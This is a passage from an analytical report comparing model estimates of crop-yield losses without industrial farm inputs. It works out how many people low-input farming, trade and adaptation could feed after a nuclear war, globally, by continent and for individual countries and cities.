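The results depend on the model's design, as an earlier version shows. In that version, *Agricultural input contributions to global crop yields* (Ahvo, 2022), a 75% cut lowered maize production by more than 50%, compared with nearly 40% in the published paper. American crop losses from a 50% cut were 42%, compared with 28% in the published paper. Between the two versions, the team added soil quality, manure and farm labour, and changed how they measured machinery, pesticides and climate. The losses may have shrunk because the first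 version counted some effects of soil or manure as effects of missing inputs.

### The estimates side by side

The table also includes the two models of fully organic farming from the previous section, because they remove some of the same inputs. One of them, by Muntwyler and colleagues, dates from 2026.

| Estimate | Area | Inputs removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Pilz | United States | All fertiliser | Maize 44%, wheat 41% |
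| Brown and Pilz | United States | More than half of refining capacity | Up to 40% of farm output |
| Harwell and Cropper | World | Fuel, fertiliser, pesticides, machinery | No overall figure; a return to 1940 yields would mean 67–75% in developed countries and 50% in developing ones |
| Cole and colleagues | World | All industrial inputs | 60% |
| Barbieri and colleagues | World | Synthetic fertiliser and pesticides | 57% of food energy from cropland |
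| Muntwyler and colleagues | EU and United Kingdom | Synthetic fertiliser and pesticides | 56% of grain and tubers |
| Moersdorf and colleagues, phase 1 | World | About 90% of fertiliser and pesticides, powered irrigation, most manure | Maize 30%, rice 32%, soybean 15%, wheat 37% |
| Moersdorf and colleagues, phase 2 | World | The rest of the fertiliser and pesticides, and all machinery | Maize 48%, rice 35%, soybean 42%, wheat 48% |
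| Ahvo and colleagues | World | 50% of fertiliser, pesticides and machinery | Maize up to 26%, wheat up to 21% |
| Ahvo and colleagues | World | 75% of the same | Maize nearly 40% |

The organic models remove only fertiliser and pesticides, yet they predict larger losses than Moersdorf and colleagues, who also remove machinery and powered irrigation. One reason is that the organic models account for the land that farmers would have to put under clover and other fodder, while Moersdorf's regression predicts the yield only of land that still grows the crop. Barbieri's nitrogen budget also lowers yields wherever the nitrogen supply falls short. The regression has no nitrogen budget and bases its prediction on how well other fields do with little fertiliser.

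The estimates also differ on where the losses would occur. The first column of the next table is calculated from Cole and colleagues' ratios of present to pre-industrial yields. For Europe, they assume that present yields are seven times as high, so a return to pre-industrial yields would mean losing six-sevenths. For Asia and Africa, Moersdorf and colleagues give an average of the two phases, which differ little.

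| Continent | Return to pre-industrial yields | Regression, phase 1 | Regression, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 86% | 25% | 44% |
| North America | 58% | 30% | 48% |
| Oceania | 58% | 30% | 48% |
| South America | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| Asia | 50% | About 32% | About 32% |
| Africa | 23% | About 26% | About 26% |

The estimates differ most for Europe. A loss of 86% is too high for Europe as a whole, because it assumes that yields everywhere have improved as much as on the best wheat land. But a loss of 44% looks too low for western Europe in the long run. Ukraine lost about 45% of its grain yield in the 1990s while it still had tractors and a little fertiliser, and its farms had previously used less fertiliser than French or German farms do now. In the random forest model, Germany and France lose about that much wheat with only half of their inputs removed. A review of long-running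 trials that Ahvo cites attributes 40–60% of yields in the United States and England to fertiliser alone. Intensively farmed land in western Europe and the American Corn Belt would therefore probably lose well over half of its yield once the nitrogen left in the soil had run out.

Farmers in most of sub-Saharan Africa use little fertiliser and few machines, and the random forest model predicts that many African countries would lose very little yield even if inputs were halved. A 26% loss therefore seems too high for parts of the region without pumped irrigation, as long as the climate stays normal and farmers can still get seed.

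The two global models differ on which input matters most. Moersdorf and colleagues rank irrigation first for three of their four crops, closely followed by machinery. Ahvo and colleagues rank fertiliser first, and in the earlier version of their model irrigation had hardly any effect. Both teams used world maps of much the same things but reached different rankings, so the rankings are a poor basis for deciding what to stockpile. Field trials are better evidence because researchers change one input and hold the rest constant, and they suggest that nitrogen matters most on most heavily farmed grain land.

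## How many people could low-input farming feed after a nuclear war?

Farms grow about twice as much food energy as people eat, mainly because livestock consume so much of it. If the climate stayed normal, the world could lose 40–50% of its yields and still feed nearly everyone, but only if most of the grain now used for animal feed and fuel went to people instead and could be delivered to them. A nuclear winter could leave too little food even then.

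### A calorie balance for the world

The 3,000 million tonnes of cereals forecast for 2026 would provide each of 8.3 billion people with about 3,400 kilocalories a day, using SCOPE's value of 3,420 kilocalories per kilogram. Cereals contain roughly two-thirds of the energy in the world's crops, so all crops together would provide about 5,000 kilocalories per person a day. Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today’s cropland. Why aren’t we?* supports this figure, since the same harvest would give 14.5 billion people about 2,900 each, a normal diet.

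Animals eat 40% of these calories and return only 5% as meat, milk and eggs, according to Project Drawdown. Biofuel and other non-food products take another 15%. The United States could redirect an especially large amount. World Resources Institute's *The World Is Growing More Crops* reports that in 2020, 35% of American maize went to animals and 31% to biofuel, while people directly ate less than 2%.

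The table below starts from 5,000 kilocalories and assumes that:

- farmers sow the same area as now and keep 5% of the harvest for seed
- working animals, tractor fuel and other non-food uses take 10%
- waste falls from about 25% of the food supply to 15%
- grazing animals and fish add 150 kilocalories a day, about half of what they supply now
- everyone needs 2,100 kilocalories a day, and the food reaches as many people as it can support.

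| Kilocalories per person per day | 40% loss | 50% loss | 60% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| After seed, animals, fuel and other uses | 2,550 | 2,125 | 1,700 |
| After waste | 2,170 | 1,810 | 1,450 |
| With grazing animals and fish | 2,320 | 1,960 | 1,600 |
| Share of people fed | Everyone | 93% | 76% |
| Share fed if feed, biofuel and waste kept their present proportions | 61% | 52% | 43% |

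On these assumptions the world could lose 46% of its harvest before food ran short, only two percentage points more than the average loss of 44% that Moersdorf and colleagues predict once stocks of inputs run out. If waste stayed at 25%, the world could lose only 39%. If animals, fuel and other uses took 25% of the harvest instead of 10%, it could lose only 34%. Farmers might also have to leave a fifth of their land bare each year to control weeds, which would turn a 50% loss of yield into a 60% loss of harvest.

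Stored food could cover a small shortfall for months or years. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The largest crop production shocks*, cite an estimate that world food stocks would last just under a year, and about six months in Africa and parts of Asia. Cole and colleagues put the world figure at four months. Four months' food is about 250,000 kilocalories per person. With a 60% loss, that would fill each person's daily gap of 500 kilocalories for about 16 months. With a 50% loss, it would last nearly five years, or eight months if people went on feeding animals and wasting food as they do now.

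### Would people stop feeding animals in time?

Cole and colleagues assume that people would quickly kill the animals they did not need for work and dry the meat over wood fires. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues expect a slower change. Their model redirects biofuel crops to human food after six months and animal feed after twelve, because a faster change might not be profitable without laws prepared in advance.

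Livestock now eat about 2,000 kilocalories of crops a day for every person on Earth, so each month of normal feeding uses nearly a month's food for all of humanity. Four months of delay would consume about as much as the whole reserve that Cole and colleagues count on.

Some precedents are encouraging. Jehn and colleagues note that people ate crops meant for animals during both world wars and China's Great Famine. Rivers and colleagues describe how British, Belgian and Dutch farmers turned to staple crops and favoured milk over meat in the Second World War. Rationing improved the diet of Britain's poorest people. But Britain had a working government and kept receiving food by sea. A government that had lost its capital and its telephones would find it much harder to make thousands of farmers slaughter their herds.

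Fair sharing matters just as much. SCOPE calculated that the grain India has left just before a new harvest could keep 82 million people alive for a year on about 1,230 kilocalories of cereals a day each, if no more food arrived. That number would fall by 28 million if 2% of the population took 3,000 kilocalories each, or by 26 million if everyone ate normally for two weeks before strict rationing began. Saving the most lives would mean refusing food to most of the country from the first day, which no government would be likely to do.

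### Moving 440 million people

Cole and colleagues calculated a food balance for each continent, assuming that yields returned to pre-industrial levels and that almost no edible crops were used for animal feed or biofuel.

| Continent | Kilocalories per person per day | Months of stored food | People to move, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 | 400 in |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 | None |
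| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 | 280 out |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 | None |
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 | 40 in |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 | 160 out |
| World | 2,400 | 4.1 | 440 |

The estimate that low-input farming could meet 115% of the world's food needs seems to leave out waste. The team put present food production at 3.8 billion tonnes of dry carbohydrate a year, with 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram. Dividing that by 2.3, their ratio of present to pre-industrial yields, gives about 2,400 kilocalories a day for each person alive in 2016. They expected post-harvest losses to fall from 35% to 17.5%. Subtracting those losses leaves about 2,000 kilocalories, slightly less than people need.

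The European figure, however, is probably much too low. It is based on yields there falling to a seventh of their present level, which implies that Europe now grows about 9,100 kilocalories per person per day. After a 60% loss, Europeans would still have about 3,600 before waste. Europe could lose roughly 70% of its harvest before it ran short, so in a normal climate most of the 280 million could probably stay, as long as French and Ukrainian grain reached the cities.

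Moving so many people looks impractical anyway. The partition of India in 1947 displaced about 15 million people, mostly over land. Cole and colleagues argue that wind-powered ships could carry far more people than necessary. But at 15 kilometres an hour, the 18,000 kilometres they give for the distance from Kenya to Texas would take 50 days, about as long as Africa's stored food would last.

Moving grain would be easier than moving people. The shortfalls in the table total about 100 million tonnes a year for Europe and Africa together, roughly a fifth of the grain that countries trade now. A ship carrying 50,000 tonnes of wheat could feed more than 220,000 people for a year, which is more people than any ship could carry. Cole and colleagues accept that other sources of food would probably make migration between continents unnecessary.

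One of those sources is new farmland. They estimate that clearing all the world's forests could raise food production to 380% of what people need, though they treat this as a last resort. The estimate assumes that forest land would yield as much as present fields, but much of it is too cold, steep or infertile. People without machines would also struggle to clear it while learning to farm by hand.

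People eat only about half of what farms grow, so a large fall in yields need not cause an equally large famine. There is also a strong case for pessimism, because the surplus is in the wrong places and its owners might not share it.

### What trade could still deliver

Jehn and colleagues modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after a worldwide loss of infrastructure and, separately, after a war that put 37 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They started from 2022 trade and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields fell. Most countries lost 25–50% of their food imports after the loss of infrastructure and 50–100% after the war.

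Wheat yields fell by a similar amount on average in both cases, but imports fell further in the nuclear winter because it did the most damage in large exporting countries such as the United States, Canada and Russia. Jehn and colleagues found that Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. Nearly all northern countries lost most or all of their maize imports. Rice imports fell less, typically by 30–50%, because India is warm and uses relatively few inputs. When the team combined both disasters, many countries lost 70–100% of their imports.

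These results probably overestimate how much grain exporters would sell. Suppose a country harvests 100 million tonnes of grain, uses 70 million and exports 30 million. If it loses a quarter of its harvest, the model cuts exports to 22.5 million tonnes and leaves 52.5 million at home. If the country kept using 70 million, only 5 million would remain for export, a fall of 83%. It could free up grain by feeding fewer animals, but it would have to choose to export what it saved.

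Rivers and colleagues point out that governments have often restricted exports after much smaller shocks, including in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) reports that rice prices rose by double-digit percentages in the year after India restricted rice exports to protect its own supply. India accounts for about a third of the world's rice trade, so export restrictions by India alone could undo the model's most reassuring result.

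Some trade might continue because exporters also need imports. Australia has wheat but imports much of its fuel and most of its pesticides, so a neighbour with a surviving refinery or fertiliser plant could trade fuel or fertiliser for wheat. The model doesn't include this kind of exchange or export bans, because it adds no new trade routes and ignores prices.

### Nuclear winter with missing inputs

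The simplest way to combine the two losses is to multiply the fractions of the harvest that each would leave. The next table does this with the 44% loss from missing inputs and the crop losses that Xia and colleagues found for three amounts of soot. It then applies the calorie balance above, assuming that food from grazing animals and fish falls in line with the climate's effect on crops. It leaves out stored food and deaths in the war.

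| Soot | Harvest left, normal inputs | People fed | Harvest left, no inputs | People fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 93% | Everyone | 52% | 96% |
| 47 Tg | 50% | 90% | 28% | 52% |
| 150 Tg | 10% | 18% | 6% | 10% |

Missing inputs make the largest difference in the middle row, where they leave another 3 billion people without food. The difference is smaller with 5 Tg of soot because the world has enough spare capacity to absorb most of the loss, and with 150 Tg because the harvest is already very small. These shares assume that food moves freely around the world, so fewer people would be fed in reality.

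Multiplying could exaggerate the harm because a crop stunted by cold needs less nitrogen. If the soil alone could supply enough nitrogen everywhere, as in the simulations of British wheat, and no other input mattered, the harvest in the 47 Tg scenario would stay at 50% of normal and feed 90% of people. The real figure is probably well below that, because many soils are poorer and weeds would still compete with crops for light.

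The combined loss is also smaller than a calculation from global averages would give if the regions that lose most to the climate also lose most to missing inputs. Suppose half the world's harvest comes from a cold north that loses 90% to the climate and 60% to missing inputs, and half from a warm south that loses 10% and 30%. Applying the average losses of 50% and 45% in turn would leave 27.5% of the harvest. Calculating each region separately leaves 33.5%, because the north has little left for the missing inputs to remove. Jehn and colleagues found the same effect in trade, where the two disasters together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

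But other effects would make the combination worse. Farmers facing a colder climate would need new seed just when the seed trade had stopped, and oxen would have less to eat. With lower yields, each tonne of grain would also take more land, diesel and seed. If the world's average wheat yield fell to 28% of its present level, farmers would harvest about 1 tonne per hectare and have to keep 18% of it for sowing, compared with the 5% in the calorie balance.

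### Adaptation without fertiliser or factories

Rivers and colleagues studied how far the world could adapt to the worst nuclear winter, with 150 Tg of soot. Their model tracks food month by month for ten years. The table gives the share of people who would get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month.

| Measures taken | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less feed, biofuel and waste | 29% | 52% |
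| Also rationing stocks and feeding people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also new food sources | 68% | 109% |

The new food sources include seaweed, sugar made from wood, protein from bacteria that eat natural gas, and 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses. Farmers would also grow hardier crops such as potatoes and sugar beet in the tropics. This shift would raise crop production in the coldest year from 11% of normal to 17%.

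Rivers and colleagues assume that countries can still buy fertiliser and seed, and that power grids and transport still work. Their plan also sends fertiliser to tropical fields, which might yield 30–44% less without inputs. If normal production is 5,000 kilocalories per person, the 17% these fields would supply is 850 kilocalories, so the loss would be 250–370 kilocalories per person. That would cut the 109% in the bottom row to between 91% and 97%.

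Losing the factories would do more harm. The seaweed farms alone would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, 300 times the amount made in 2016, and the greenhouses would need vast areas of plastic. Without the new foods, the share of people fed would drop to 69%, and missing inputs could reduce it to around 60%. If food trade stopped as well, less than half the world would eat. Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best-case response and think missing inputs could reduce yields massively. They hope that hardy crops already grown in tropical highlands, and the incentive to trade seed for future food, would limit the losses.

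### A combatant, an importer and an exporter

SCOPE's country estimates date from the 1980s but are still useful for comparing how much food different countries have to spare. They assume that animals eat no grain and that war destroys the same share of people and food. The last column converts the estimates into the share of a normal grain harvest that each country could lose and still feed its survivors for a year.

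| Country | Days one grain harvest would last | Loss it could bear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,000 | 82% |
| United Kingdom | 600 | 39% |
| Japan | 190 | None; 48% short already |
| Kenya | 251 | None; 31% short already |
| Argentina | 1,105 | 67% |
| Australia | 1,856 | 80% |

A combatant such as the United States could lose most of its yield and still grow enough food if the climate stayed normal. Getting the food to people would be harder, because much of the grain is in the Midwest, many survivors would be near the coasts, and the railways between them run through likely targets. Britain has much less to spare. SCOPE cites estimates that attacks of different sizes would kill or injure between 20% and 90% of its people and destroy much of its fuel, power and transport.

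Countries that depend on imports could run short of food even if they were not attacked. SCOPE found that Japan, which it treated as a likely target, could not feed its people even with a full harvest and no attack. If rice yields also fell by 35%, as the main global model predicts, home-grown grain would feed only about a third of them. Kenya imported all its nitrogen fertiliser and crude oil, and SCOPE thought that losing imported farm inputs could cut maize yields by up to a tonne per hectare, about half the crop. But three-quarters of Kenyans belonged to farming households, and many had gardens. Kenya's population has roughly tripled since then.

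Food exporters have the best prospects. SCOPE estimated that Australia could easily feed its people unless production fell below a quarter of normal. New Zealand has a similar advantage because it exports so much milk and meat. Boyd and Wilson report that feeding the whole country would take 84,000 hectares if people lived on potatoes, 117,000 if they lived on wheat and 642,000 if they lived on milk.

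Those figures rely on today's yields. If missing inputs halved the wheat yield and the worst nuclear winter cut it by a further 61%, New Zealand would need about 600,000 hectares, nearly all of its present cropland. It also has a lot of pasture that farmers could plough if they had the fuel and seed. New Zealand could probably survive even this combination, but it would have far less food to export than in peacetime.

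### Feeding one city

Boyd and Wilson estimate that Palmerston North could feed a fifth of its people from land inside the city if residents planted peas on three-quarters of the available space. Aerial photographs showed 730 hectares of suitable gardens and open ground, about a fifth of the built-up area. Potatoes grown on 1,140 hectares just outside the city could feed the other residents, with another 110 hectares of canola for tractor fuel.

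The study assumes that electricity and piped water continue and that the nearby farms keep their normal yields. If potato yields fell to 38% of normal, as on American organic farms, the city would need 3,000 hectares of potatoes. It would also need about 790 hectares of canola if that crop went without fertiliser too. The total is slightly larger than the city's built-up area but less than a tenth of the land within its official limits.

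In the worst nuclear winter, with farm inputs still available, city plots would feed only about 3% of residents. Nearby farms would need to grow almost 6,300 hectares of sugar beet and 1,500 of canola. A small city surrounded by fields might still have that much land within reach.

Large cities have similar shares of usable land but many more people per hectare. CUNY SPH's *Assessing the potential to scale up urban agriculture in the Global North* (2026) reports that 12–24% of the area of New York, London, Paris and two smaller European cities is physically suitable for growing food. Feeding 9 million Londoners on low-input potatoes would take about 3,700 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Greater London. They would eat about 24,500 tonnes a day, or nearly 1,000 lorryloads. Feeding them on wheat instead would take only about 220 lorryloads a day, so wheat would be the better choice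 for a city short of diesel.
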